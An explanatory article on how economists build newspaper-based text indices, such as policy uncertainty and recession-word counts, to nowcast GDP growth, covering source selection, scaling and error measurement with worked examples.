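# Newspaper-based text indicators for nowcasting economic activity

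## Why newspapers are used to estimate current GDP growth

A newspaper-based text indicator is a series of numbers that economists compute from newspaper articles to track an economy. Some indicators count the articles that contain chosen words, such as "recession". Others measure how positive or negative the wording is. One of their main uses is to estimate how fast an economy is growing now, before the official figure comes out.

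That official figure is the growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what producers resident in a country or area produce. Statisticians remove the effects of price changes and regular seasonal changes, then compare each quarter with the one before. For the third quarter of 2026, Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) gave growth of 0.4%, after 0.2%, 0.0% and 0.6% in the three previous quarters. These rates are so small that an error of 0.2 percentage points can make a stagnant economy appear to be growing.

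A nowcast is an estimate of growth in the current quarter, or in one that has just ended, that forecasters make before the official figure appears. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, report that the European Central Bank's (ECB) models produced twelve estimates for the third quarter of 2025, one every two weeks from early May to mid-October. The estimates from May and June were forecasts, because the quarter had not begun, and those from July on were nowcasts. The central estimate stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% until the last round, two weeks before the official figure, when it fell just below 0.2%.

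### How long the official figure takes

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes each quarter's GDP several times. These are the dates for the third quarter of 2026:

| Eurostat's estimate | Days after the quarter ends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary flash | about 30 | 30 October 2026 |
| Second flash | about 45 | 13 November 2026 |
| First regular estimate | about 65 | 7 December 2026 |
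| Second regular estimate | about 110 | 19 January 2027 |

"Flash estimate" usually means the first of these, though some studies forecast the 45-day figure instead. A recession that began on 1 July would not show up in euro area GDP until 30 October, four months later. National offices set their own calendars around the same deadlines (Eurostat, 2025). According to *Nowcasting GDP Growth by Reading Newspapers* (Bortoli, Combes and Renault, 2018), the French statistical office Insee publishes estimates after 30, 60 and 85 days, and the growth rate can change for another three years after that.

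The first GDP estimate comes out early because it leaves out some data. Eurostat had data from 19 member states for its October release, and describes the sources as incomplete. Revisions can be large compared with growth itself. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.1% in both the euro area and the EU* (2026) put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.1%, which was later revised to 0.0%. The second-quarter estimate rose from 0.4% in July (Xinhua's *Eurozone GDP up 0.4 pct in Q2*, 2026) to 0.6% by September (Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%*, 2026).

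Ireland probably accounts for much of this. The estimate of its second-quarter growth rose from 3.9% to 10.2% between the two releases. Eraslan and colleagues note that multinationals' investments in intellectual property there have long distorted the euro area total. The tone of newspaper articles seems unlikely to predict a swing of that kind.

### Hard data and survey data

While they wait for GDP figures, forecasters use monthly data. Hard data, such as industrial output and retail sales, measure activity directly but arrive 30 to 45 days after the month they describe. Bortoli and colleagues note that French industrial output for January 2016 came out on 15 March. Forecasters therefore had no hard data about the first quarter for most of that quarter.

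Survey data record what firms and households say about the economy. Insee sends business leaders a monthly questionnaire and summarises the answers as an "opinion balance", the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. If 40% of firms report that business is improving and 25% that it is getting worse, the balance is +15. Surveys come out around the end of the month they cover, so nowcasts rely on them more than on hard data until the third month of the quarter.

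A news index is mostly an alternative to surveys, which also provide qualitative information early. In recent years, the pandemic hit hotels and travel while online services grew, and the energy crisis then hit heavy industry. Eraslan and colleagues found that the link between surveys and activity had become weaker and less stable, and the ECB shifted its models towards a more even mix of surveys and hard data. This leaves room for another early indicator, but a news index measures something close to what surveys measure, so its link to GDP may weaken for the same reasons.

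### What news offers

Newspapers are useful for estimating current GDP growth because they are available quickly. In *Measuring economic outlook in the news* (2025), Beck, Eckert and colleagues at the Swiss National Bank use an archive that grows by about 100,000 articles a month, and new articles usually reach them two business days after publication. They point out that newspapers cover a policy announcement or a market shock immediately, while it may take weeks to show in a survey. Daily articles can also be combined into a less frequent index. Bortoli and colleagues chose a monthly one, partly because a daily series looked too volatile, with fewer articles at weekends.

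Apart from corrections, news text also stays the same after publication, while hard data are revised. In the ECB's nowcasts for the third quarter of 2025, for example, the upward change on 16 September came largely from revisions to industrial output figures for earlier months. An index built from news text can still change if its builder alters the word list, adds newspapers or rescales the series.

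Newspapers also cover a wider range of subjects than surveys, whose fixed lists of questions are slow to change. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024), in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, built six indices for each of five countries from the same articles by changing the search terms. Two of the six covered the financial sector and monetary policy, which the European Commission's surveys leave out. The financial index differed between countries in plausible ways. It fell sharply in Germany and the United Kingdom in the recession of 2008–09, when the news was about those countries' banks and their losses in the United States. In France, Italy and Spain, the sharp fall came in the next recession, with the Greek debt crisis. Extending an index takes little work only once the articles have been collected, and this corpus (the collection of articles behind an index) contained about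 27 million of them.

News may also contain things that no statistician thought to ask about. Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues, in *Machine learning the news for better macroeconomic forecasting*, call these "unknown unknowns", borrowing Donald Rumsfeld's phrase. They argue that journalists will write about any threat to the national economy, whether or not an official series exists for it. But when they added popular ready-made text measures to a forecast that already used standard data, the vast majority brought no improvement. Text measures are most likely to help early in the quarter, when industrial output and retail sales figures are still missing, as Medina Magro and Saiz found in *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy*.

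### Reporting the economy or moving it

There are two explanations of why newspaper text might help, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One reason to use newspapers is that journalists report economic events before statisticians measure them. When a factory closes, the local paper covers it that week, but the lost output appears in the industrial figures about six weeks later. Ferrari and Le Mezo (2020), in *Using information in newspaper articles as an indicator of real economic activity*, expected their index to react quickly for this reason. The same reasoning led Bortoli and colleagues to exclude articles about figures from Insee and other official bodies. They wanted information independent of those sources, since an article that repeats last quarter's GDP adds nothing to a model that already includes that figure.

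The second explanation is that news changes what people expect and therefore what they do. Doms and Morin (2004), in *Consumer Sentiment, the Economy, and the News Media*, describe three channels. Newspapers pass on data and experts' opinions; the tone and volume of coverage are themselves a signal; and heavier coverage makes people update their expectations more often. They found evidence for all three, including periods when reporting diverged from actual events and consumer sentiment followed the reporting. This evidence does not by itself show that the changes in sentiment affected spending or GDP.

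Some economists think mood and stories can affect the economy, and they have several names for this. Keynes wrote of "animal spirits", and Medina Magro and Saiz use "sentiment shocks" for changes in optimism with no basis in economic fundamentals. Robert Shiller's "narrative economics", which Imperial College London's *Does economic reporting affect business cycles* summarises, is about stories that spread from person to person and alter economic decisions.

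The two explanations are hard to separate with data. Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2017) quote an objection by the political scientists Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien that if media coverage predicts what the public thinks about the economy, that may only be because it captures the economy very well. Turrell and colleagues mention both explanations but do not choose between them.

A newspaper index can help nowcast GDP if it moves with GDP and is available before the official figures. This is true even if news coverage has no effect on what people buy, so an index that nowcasts well is not evidence that newspapers cause recessions.

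### From the R-word to daily indices

An early and very simple newspaper indicator was *The Economist*'s R-word index, which counted the stories in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* that used the word "recession" each quarter. The magazine reported that the index had pinpointed the start of the American recessions of 1981, 1990 and 2001, but the passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *The Economist's "R-Word Index"* (2008) gives no count of false alarms. Doms and Morin extended the idea to thirty large American newspapers and added an index of articles about layoffs (San Francisco Fed, 2004). In *Using newspapers for tracking the business cycle*, Iselin and Siliverstovs (2016) made recession-word indices for Germany and Switzerland, and in the same year Baker, Bloom and Davis published their widely used index of economic policy uncertainty. At the ECB, Ferrari and Le Mezo computed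 the share of American articles about a slowdown for every day since January 1970. Other indices measure the tone of articles instead of counting them. The San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index* scores economic articles from 24 American newspapers, goes back to 1980 and is updated weekly. The newest indices use language models. In *Parsing the pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) apply them to financial news to produce daily measures of sentiment about American growth and inflation.

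### Which country, which newspapers, which dictionary

Anyone who builds a news index has to decide which country the text should be about, where the newspapers should come from, and which word list to score them with. Discussions of news indices often conflate these separate decisions.

A *country-specific index* uses only text about one country. A *general news index* uses all the news in a corpus without separating it by country, and forecasters apply the same series to every country or to a whole area. The euro area index of Medina Magro and Saiz is an average of four country-specific indices, for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, rather than a general news index.

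*Local press* and *foreign press* refer to where a newspaper is published, regardless of which country it covers. Barbaglia and colleagues discuss a sentence from the French paper *La Tribune* in September 2020, which covered the French recession in its first half and the Italian one in its second. Their method assigns only the first half to France. The second half would belong in an index for Italy, for which *La Tribune* is foreign press. A country-specific index can therefore come entirely from foreign newspapers. Collecting Italian newspapers is not enough to build an index for Italy, because they also write about other countries, such as the United States.

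The *dictionary* is a list of words with positive or negative scores. A general-purpose dictionary, such as the Harvard IV psychological list, was not designed for economic text, whereas Loughran and McDonald's list was designed for finance. A news index can use either type of dictionary, whatever its geographic coverage.

The distinctions matter most when comparing two indices. Suppose an index built from Italian newspapers with an economic dictionary predicts Italian GDP better than one built from British newspapers with a general-purpose dictionary. Because the indices differ in both newspapers and dictionary, the comparison does not show whether the local press or the dictionary explains the better prediction.

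### Measuring a nowcast's errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-squared error, or RMSE (some studies write RMSFE, with an F for "forecast"). Take the error in each quarter, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_t-y_t)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the nowcast for quarter $t$, $y_t$ is official growth and $n$ is the number of quarters. The *relative* RMSE is the RMSE of the model with news divided by that of a benchmark model without news. A value below 1 means the model with news had a lower RMSE.

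Here is an invented example, in per cent:

| Quarter | Official growth | Benchmark nowcast | Nowcast with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The benchmark's errors are −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. Their squares sum to 0.22 and average 0.055, so the RMSE is about 0.23 percentage points. With news, the errors are −0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and the RMSE is about 0.18. The relative RMSE is 0.77, so adding news appears to have cut the RMSE by 23%.

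The gain in RMSE depends on the third quarter, however. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, and the benchmark's one large miss, in that quarter, accounts for almost 75% of its total squared error. Without the third quarter, the relative RMSE is 1.22, which means the model with news does worse than the benchmark. The mean absolute error, which Eraslan and colleagues use, averages the size of the errors without squaring them. Over all four quarters, it gives a ratio of 0.875, a smaller gain from the same nowcasts.

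Some studies report a ratio of mean squared errors without taking the square root, which makes gains look bigger. Barbaglia and colleagues, for example, report reductions of more than 20% at some forecast horizons. A 20% reduction in mean squared error is a relative RMSE of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%.

The results also depend on the benchmark. Bortoli and colleagues use one that contains only past GDP growth and another that also includes Insee's business survey. The second is a harder test of whether news adds any information.

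Finally, official growth figures are revised, so researchers must choose which release to compare a nowcast with. A nowcast of 0.4% for the euro area in the second quarter of 2026 matched the official figure on 30 July but was 0.2 points too low by 7 September. Bortoli and colleagues score their models against the first published figures because people judge forecasters by those. They got very similar results with a recent version of the GDP series.

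## Choosing the newspapers: local or foreign, and how many

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the newspapers behind an index. *Using Newspapers for Textual Indicators* (Andres-Escayola, Ghirelli and colleagues, 2022) lists 27 text indices from earlier research. They use anywhere from one source to more than 100, and about 30% use only one. Most of the indices use local press. Six use only foreign press, usually because the same few international papers cover many countries, which makes the countries' indices easier to compare.

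### Archives, editions and filters

Economists often search for articles in a commercial archive such as Factiva, which belongs to Dow Jones and tags articles by country and subject. Dow Jones has also sold articles in bulk for computer analysis through its DNA service. GDELT, a free project that monitors online news worldwide, mostly supplies data about articles, such as the places they mention and a tone score, rather than their full text. An index built on GDELT therefore depends on which websites it monitors and how it scores articles.

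A count index needs less text than a tone index, which scores the words themselves. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) included the *Boston Globe* and *USA Today* in their economic policy uncertainty index even though they could not get the full articles, because they only needed to know how many articles matched their search. Headlines and opening lines are easier to get than full text, since many newspapers charge for the rest, and one Swiss nowcast relies on opening lines alone. They usually contain the main news but leave few words to score. Full text provides more words but also includes passing mentions, so an article about a new factory that mentions the 2008 recession in its last paragraph may be counted as a recession story.

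Andres-Escayola and colleagues used print editions, except for the Argentine website *Infobae*. Space in print is limited, so editors select the more important stories. Online editions have no such limit, and the number of articles can grow for reasons unrelated to the economy.

Some researchers instead use a program to collect, or scrape, articles from newspapers' websites. *Beyond time delays* (Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, 2024) examines how scraping distorts measures of the news people read online. An economic corpus faces similar risks, because a program that collects a 2019 article today may get a later, corrected version or only a notice asking the reader to subscribe. Saving each page on the day it appears is safer, but it takes years to build a usable history this way.

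Commercial archives change too. Karstens, Soules and Dietrich, in *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases*, raise several problems with the archives Factiva and Nexis Uni. Their appendix compares the sources each offers and how much search results vary over time. The same search may therefore give a different count a year later. Baker and colleagues report that the searches behind one set of their indices were run on 12 February 2015. Also saving the monthly counts and a list of the matching articles would let researchers trace later changes.

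The last step is to filter out irrelevant articles. For Latin America, Andres-Escayola and colleagues used Factiva's tags to remove sport and leisure articles and to keep only those about the relevant country. Without the country filter, an Argentine article about Chileans in Argentina reacting to the 2019 unrest in Chile could raise the index for Argentina. An earlier version of their indices kept any article that named the country. They changed this because English-language articles often name several Latin American countries but are mainly about one. The two versions gave very similar results.

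A filter applied to the count of matching articles should also apply to the total that the count is divided by. Suppose a newspaper publishes 3,000 articles a month and 60 match the search, a share of 2%. If it adds 600 sports articles during a World Cup and they stay in the total, the share falls to 1.7% with no change in economic news.

### A comparison of local and foreign press

Andres-Escayola and colleagues directly tested the choice of newspapers for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Spain. For each country, they built three versions of the policy uncertainty index, one from local press, one from foreign press and one from both. The index is based on the share of articles that contain at least one word about the economy, one about policy and one about uncertainty.

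The foreign press consists of eleven English-language titles:

- American: *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times*, *Chicago Tribune* and *The Boston Globe*
- British: *The Times*, *The Telegraph*, *The Guardian* and *The Economist*
- Canadian: *The Globe and Mail*

For the Latin American countries, it also includes the seven Spanish titles that serve as local press for Spain. The local titles, with the year in which Factiva's coverage of the later ones begins, are:

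| Country | In Factiva by November 2002 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | *La Nación* | *Clarín* (2005), *Infobae* (2018) |
| Brazil | *Folha de São Paulo*, *O Globo*, *O Estado de São Paulo* | *Correio Braziliense*, *Estado de Minas* (both 2013), Agência Brasil (2016) |
| Chile | *El Mercurio*, *El Diario Financiero* | *La Tercera* (2014), *Pulso* (2015) |
| Colombia | *Portafolio* | *El Espectador* (2008), *El Nuevo Siglo* (2017) |
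| Mexico | *El Universal*, *El Economista*, Agencia Mexicana de Noticias | *El Financiero*, *Reforma* (both 2004), *La Jornada* (2008) |
| Peru | *El Comercio* | *Gestión* (2013), *La República*, Andina (both 2018) |
| Spain | *El País*, *El Mundo*, *ABC*, *La Vanguardia*, *Expansión*, *Cinco Días* | *El Economista* (2008) |

According to the paper, the analysis starts in November 2002 so that every country has at least three local sources. However, the paper's list of dates shows that Argentina, Colombia and Peru had one at that point and Chile had two. Peru's local index used only *El Comercio* until September 2013.

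Each newspaper's monthly count of matching articles was divided by the total number of articles it published that month if it was local, or by the number of its articles about the country if it was foreign. Each newspaper's series was then divided by its standard deviation, so that all were equally volatile, and the series were averaged and rescaled to a mean of 100. Because every newspaper has the same weight, the pooled index for Argentina mostly reflects the foreign press once all newspapers are available, with 18 foreign sources and three local ones.

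#### Do the indices react to the same events?

The authors first listed the events at which either index rose at least two standard deviations above its average. They then checked whether the other index had also risen, using lower thresholds of one and half a standard deviation. Counting the events in their lists gives:

| Country | Events | Both indices above two standard deviations | Only one index above even half a standard deviation |
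|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Brazil | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Chile | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Colombia | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Mexico | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Peru | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Spain | 11 | 4 | 0 |

They conclude that the indices from local and foreign papers are broadly similar. That fits Spain well but seems too strong for Colombia, where half of the events appear in only one of the two indices. The threshold of half a standard deviation is also low, since a normally distributed series would exceed it in about 31% of months.

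Some of the differences between the local and foreign indices make sense. Only the local indices peaked for Argentina's primary elections in August 2017 and a mass workers' protest in Chile in August 2003, while only the foreign ones peaked when Brazil elected Jair Bolsonaro and Mexico elected Andrés Manuel López Obrador in 2018.

#### Do they imply the same effect on GDP?

The second comparison used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which several variables depend on their own and each other's past values. The authors estimated it for Spain, Brazil, Mexico and an average of the six Latin American countries, with quarterly data from 2003 to 2019:

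$$y_t = c + A_1y_{t-1} + A_2y_{t-2} + A_3y_{t-3} + A_4y_{t-4} + D\eta_t$$

The vector $y_t$ contains five variables in this order: the VIX (a measure of expected volatility in American share prices), the uncertainty index, portfolio capital flows as a share of GDP, GDP growth and inflation. The constants are in $c$, the effects of the previous four quarters are in the matrices $A_1$ to $A_4$, and the unexpected shocks are in $\eta_t$. The matrix $D$ has zeros above its diagonal, so within a quarter a shock can affect only its own variable and those listed after it. An uncertainty shock can therefore change GDP growth in the same quarter, while a GDP shock takes at least a quarter to affect uncertainty. The model also assumes that the four domestic variables never affect the VIX.

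With 68 quarters of data and up to 21 coefficients in each equation, ordinary estimates would be unreliable, so the paper used a Bayesian method that pulls the coefficients towards simple default values. Even so, the results became meaningless with five or more lags.

They then estimated how GDP growth responds to an unexpected rise of one standard deviation in the uncertainty index, roughly the size of its rise during the Brazilian truck drivers' strike of May 2018. Growth fell by about 0.2 percentage points and took about two years to return to its trend. The response was very similar whether the index used local newspapers, foreign newspapers or both.

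Placing the uncertainty index last in the order of variables for Latin America, so that it could react to GDP in the same quarter, made the effects smaller and less significant. They remained similar in direction for local and foreign press.

With so few quarters, the responses could be similar only because there is too little data to distinguish the two kinds of press. A more convincing check separated what the local and foreign indices had in common from what was specific to each. Shocks to the common part gave nearly the same GDP response as before, while shocks to the specific parts gave responses with no economic interpretation. Much of the difference between the two indices may therefore be noise.

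This study tests uncertainty indices and how GDP responds to them, not nowcast accuracy. Two indices can give the same average response over 17 years even if one reacts a month earlier. Quarterly data would hide that difference, which could matter a lot to a nowcaster. The results support using foreign papers where local ones are hard to get, but they do not show that foreign papers are as good as local ones for nowcasting, or that a tone index would behave the same way.

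### One newspaper or several

Andres-Escayola and colleagues repeated the exercise for Spain, Brazil and Mexico with one local newspaper at a time. Their 2023 summary shows results for six Spanish, three Brazilian and three Mexican newspapers. They compared each GDP response with the range that contained the middle 68% of estimates from the pooled index. The responses from single newspapers often fell outside this range, and they conclude that an index from one newspaper may give biased results.

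"Biased" here means different from the pooled index, since nobody knows the true response. Political slant could cause such a difference, but so could chance. Baker and colleagues found that only 0.5% of articles in ten leading American newspapers contained both an economy word and an uncertainty word. At that rate, a paper with 3,000 articles a month would have about 15. A count of 15 typically varies by around 4, or 26%, through chance alone. Ten such papers together would have about 150, which typically varies by about 12, or 8%.

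In the journal version of the study, Andres-Escayola, Ghirelli and colleagues (2023) tried all 127 possible combinations of local sources for Spain, and 56 combinations each for Brazil and Mexico. The risk of a biased response fell as the number of sources rose. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a combination of six papers has more in common with the full set than a single paper does.

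A simple formula helps in deciding how many papers are enough. Suppose each paper's series is the same signal plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two papers have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of an average of $n$ papers is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, three newspapers reduce the error variance to 53% of its value for one newspaper, and seven reduce it to 40%. It cannot fall below 30%, however many are added. Most of the gain comes from the first few papers. After that, adding a paper whose errors are different, such as one from another country or with different politics, helps more than adding another similar one.

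Economists at the Spanish central bank have continued to use many sources. In *Uncertainty crossing borders*, Andres Escayola, Molina and colleagues cover eleven Latin American countries and estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty reduces GDP growth by up to 0.26 percentage points. This is close to the earlier result, although they used a different model.

### How a set of newspapers becomes unrepresentative

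Adding papers does not help much if they all share the same fault, or if the set changes over time.

#### Political slant

Newspapers can take opposite positions on economic issues, and a paper may describe the same growth figure more favourably when the party it supports is in power. This is more harmful than a constant slant, because the index can jump after an election even though the economy has not changed. A constant slant mostly affects the average level of the paper's series, and rescaling removes that effect.

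Baker and colleagues found that counts of uncertainty words moved very similarly in left-leaning and right-leaning American papers, which suggests that political slant has little effect on such counts. A tone index may be more vulnerable to slant because it depends on how favourable the wording is. Andres-Escayola and colleagues chose papers from almost the whole political spectrum in each country. An index builder can also compute separate indices for left-leaning and right-leaning papers and compare them around changes of government.

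#### State control and censorship

When a government suppresses bad news, an index built from local papers may stay flat during a downturn. Baker and colleagues therefore used the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong paper, for China. For Russia they used *Kommersant*, a business-focused paper that was reportedly fairly free of government pressure. The Russian index responded to events such as the 1998 financial crisis but was noisy because it came from only one paper.

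Such choices need regular review, as Hong Kong's 2020 national security law shows. Foreign newspapers offer another way around censorship, although their correspondents may also struggle to get information in a controlled country. Even in freer countries, some sources are state news agencies, such as Agência Brasil and Peru's Andina, which has a quarter of the weight in Peru's local index from 2018. Computing the indices without these agencies would show whether they affect the results.

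#### Readers unlike the population

Business newspapers write for managers and investors, so an index based on them probably gives too much weight to financial markets and large companies. In the Colombian case above, for example, the local index came entirely from *Portafolio*, a business daily, until February 2008.

How much the choice of newspapers matters depends on why news helps with nowcasting. A business paper with good coverage of the whole economy could work well if newspapers are useful because they report events early. But if they are useful because they influence consumers, the index should include papers that ordinary consumers read. A British index by Kalamara and colleagues (2022), listed by Andres-Escayola and colleagues, combines *The Guardian* with two popular tabloids, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Mirror*. Weighting papers by circulation is another option, but it would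 let one or two large titles dominate.

#### Foreign papers that notice a country only in a crisis

Foreign editors have little reason to report on ordinary growth in a small country. The number of matching articles divided by all of a foreign paper's articles would rise in every crisis simply because the country was in the news. Dividing by articles about the country avoids this, but in quiet months there may be very few of them. If a paper publishes five articles about Peru, the share would double from 20% to 40% when two match the search instead of one.

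Andres-Escayola and colleagues found five peaks that matched no relevant event, all in the foreign-press indices: two for Argentina, two for Peru and one for Chile. They replaced each with the average of the series, which a nowcaster could not have done at the time because that average includes later months. It would be better to set a minimum number of articles in advance and combine several newspapers or months when the count falls below it. Banco de España's *Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) Indices for Latin America* now cover 18 countries, using only local press for the six Central American countries and the Dominican Republic.

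#### Titles that enter or leave the archive

Dividing each newspaper's series by its standard deviation makes the series equally volatile, but their averages can still differ. Suppose one newspaper's series averages 2, and a second newspaper, whose series averages 4, enters the archive. The combined average rises from 2 to 3, a 50% jump with no change in the news. Peru's local index could have had such a break in September 2018, when the number of sources went from two to four.

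One solution is to use only titles available for the whole period, though in Peru that would leave a single paper. Another is to calculate each month's change from the papers available in both that month and the one before, then link the changes together. A third is to rescale a new paper to match the existing index over a period when both are available. Whichever method they use, index builders should publish the start and end dates of every title, as Andres-Escayola and colleagues did.

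#### Repeated agency copy

Newspapers buy many stories from news agencies such as Reuters, so the same text can appear in ten papers on the same day. The index then counts one journalist's report ten times. In the formula above, these shared stories raise $\rho$, so ten papers may contain little more information than three. The problem is worse when the corpus also includes the agency's own stories, as it does for Brazil, Mexico and Peru.

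A program can find copies by splitting each article into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words and measuring how many sequences two articles share. The builder of the index then keeps only the earliest version. But deleting every copy may remove useful information, because a story that ten editors chose to print is probably important. Computing the index with and without copies is a reasonable way to check whether removing them changes the results.

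#### Shrinking newsrooms

A newspaper that lays off reporters may publish fewer articles of its own and rely more on news agencies. Measuring economic news as a share of all articles, instead of a raw count, corrects for the smaller number of articles but not for a change in the mix of articles. If the paper closes its regional offices and keeps its sports pages, the share of economic news falls and the index drifts downwards. A forecasting model could treat this drift as a slow change in the economy.

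Political scientists have paid some attention to how the media industry affects text data. In *Unreported Realities*, Parkinson uses interviews with 15 journalists working in the Middle East and Africa to show how news production shapes the material that researchers later treat as data. Someone building an economic index can track each newspaper's monthly article count and share of agency copy, and look for breaks when the newspaper cuts staff. Dividing by the number of economic articles instead of all articles makes the index less sensitive to cuts elsewhere in the newspaper, but removes any information in the amount of economic coverage.

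## Turning articles into a daily index: counts and tone

Once economists have chosen their newspapers, they need a rule for turning the articles into one number per day or month. The simplest rule is to count the articles that contain certain words, which requires no judgement about whether an article is good or bad news.

### Counting articles about policy uncertainty

The best-known recipe comes from Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*. Their monthly American index uses ten newspapers and starts in January 1985. An article is a hit if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

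- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count. The six policy terms were chosen by comparing about 32,000 combinations of terms with human readings of the same articles. Leaving out any one of them makes little difference to the index.

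Requiring all three groups keeps out a lot of political news. In a large archive, Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the partial American government shutdowns between November 1995 and January 1996. Only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, so the index has no large spike for those months.

The hits become an index in four steps:

1. For each newspaper $i$ and month $t$, divide the hits by all the articles the paper published. This gives a share, $X_{it}$.
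2. Divide the share by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of that paper's share from 1985 to 2009.
3. Average the results across the $n$ papers to get $Z_t$.
4. Divide by $M$, the average of $Z_t$ from 1985 to 2009, and multiply by 100.

$$\text{Index}_t=\frac{100}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{X_{it}}{\sigma_i}$$

Here is an invented month with two newspapers:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
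| Hits | 30 | 5 |
| All articles | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share | 3% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the share | 1% | 0.25% |
| Scaled value | 3 | 4 |

The average of the scaled values is 3.5. If the average over the base period was 2.5, the index is 140, or 40% above its normal level.

Without the first step, the index would rise whenever newspapers published more articles. If paper A grew from 1,000 articles to 1,500 with the same mix of stories, its hits would rise from 30 to 45. Some archives outside the United States do not give a paper's total number of articles. For those papers, Baker and colleagues divided by the number of articles containing "today", a common and neutral word.

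Without the second step, paper A would dominate the index. A one-standard-deviation rise in its share would add 0.5 percentage points to the average share, while a one-standard-deviation rise in paper B's share would add only 0.125. After scaling, each adds 0.5 to $Z_t$. Without the third step, the index would contain all the chance variation of a single paper.

The fourth step only makes the number easier to read. A regression would give the same nowcast with 3.5 as with 140, because its coefficient would adjust. A fixed base period is still useful because it keeps old values from changing when new months arrive.

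According to the *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database, the monthly figure was 387 in January 2026, up from 290 in December. The index measures how often newspapers use certain words, and that usage changes over time, so a figure nearly four times the base-period average does not mean that uncertainty was four times as great. Baker and colleagues found that a version of the index going back to 1900 has drifted upwards since the 1960s. They suggest growing political polarisation or a larger economic role for government as possible reasons. Because of this drift, changes over a few months are easier to interpret than differences between decades.

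#### Choosing words for another time or place

Vocabulary also differs between periods and countries. For the version going back to 1900, Baker and colleagues added "business", "industry", "commerce" and "commercial" to the economy words, and "tariff" and "war" to the policy words. The longer list of economy words made little difference in recent decades but seemed to work better in the early twentieth century. For other countries, they asked economists fluent in the language to help with the word lists. The Japanese policy list includes "BOJ", for the Bank of Japan, and the Indian one includes "customs duties".

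A longer list is not always better. The World Bank's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index (EPU)* uses the same scaling steps but adds words such as "unknown", "unstable", "fluctuations" and "risk" to the uncertainty group. This would help in a small country where few articles match the original words. But "risk" is common in financial journalism, so it probably also brings in many articles about insurance, lending and investment products that have little to do with policy.

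A policy uncertainty index is a rather indirect measure for nowcasting because it rises before close elections and during wars, whether or not output is falling. Counting articles about recessions is more direct.

### Counting articles about recessions

*The Economist*'s R-word index counts stories that use the word "recession". In January 2008 the magazine reported, in a passage quoted by Naked Capitalism, that the index had soared after several years at an extremely low level. The quarter had just begun, so the magazine had scaled up a few weeks of stories to a quarterly rate. It warned that the jump would have to last the whole quarter to be comparable with earlier recessions.

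The R-word index is a raw count. Ferrari and Le Mezo (2021), in *Text-based recession probabilities*, instead use the daily share of articles about an American recession or slowdown, because newspapers have published more and more articles since the 1980s. They use only domestic news in American newspapers, so that a recession abroad does not raise the index.

When long-term interest rates fall close to or below short-term rates, investors often take it as a sign of a coming recession, and journalists write about it. But central banks can push long-term rates down by buying bonds, which may produce recession articles without any new information about the economy. Ferrari and Le Mezo also recomputed the index without articles that mentioned the yield curve, the usual name for this comparison of interest rates, and their main conclusions did not change.

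Another research group, at Imperial College London, counts how often "recession" appears in the *Financial Times* and divides by the number of articles about the American economy. The choice of denominator can greatly change how much the index moves. Suppose a newspaper's 1,000 articles normally include 100 about the economy, and 10 of those mention a recession. In a crisis, 200 are about the economy, and 40 of those mention a recession. Recession stories quadruple as a share of all articles, from 1% to 4%, but only double as a share of economic articles, from 10% to 20%.

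The group later added the word "depression". On 1 April 2020, this version already showed a very high probability, by historical standards, of an American recession in March. The Chicago Fed's activity index, which summarises 85 monthly series, gave a similar signal on 20 April, almost three weeks later. That lead is useful, though most people already knew about the downturn by then.

#### The surge of 2022

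A count of articles that use the word "recession" includes them all, whether the writer expects a recession, doubts that one is coming or is explaining what one is. Axios' *The meta-recession is (probably) over* (2022) reported the company Signal AI's count of American economics stories with "recession" in the headline or first paragraph. There were 21,576 in the week of 13 June 2022 and 6,882 in the week ending 25 July. Axios joked that its own story, about the decline in recession stories, would count too.

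Fortune's *How did so many economists get the recession signals wrong?* (2024) describes this period as one of false alarms. It cites Ryan Boyle, an economist at Northern Trust, who notes that US GDP shrank in each of the first two quarters of 2022. That meets a common definition of a recession, but Boyle still lists it among the signals that turned out to be wrong. The surge in recession stories was therefore a false alarm if the index is meant to predict recessions. The index still had the right sign as a nowcast of GDP growth, although the number of stories did not show how mild the contraction was.

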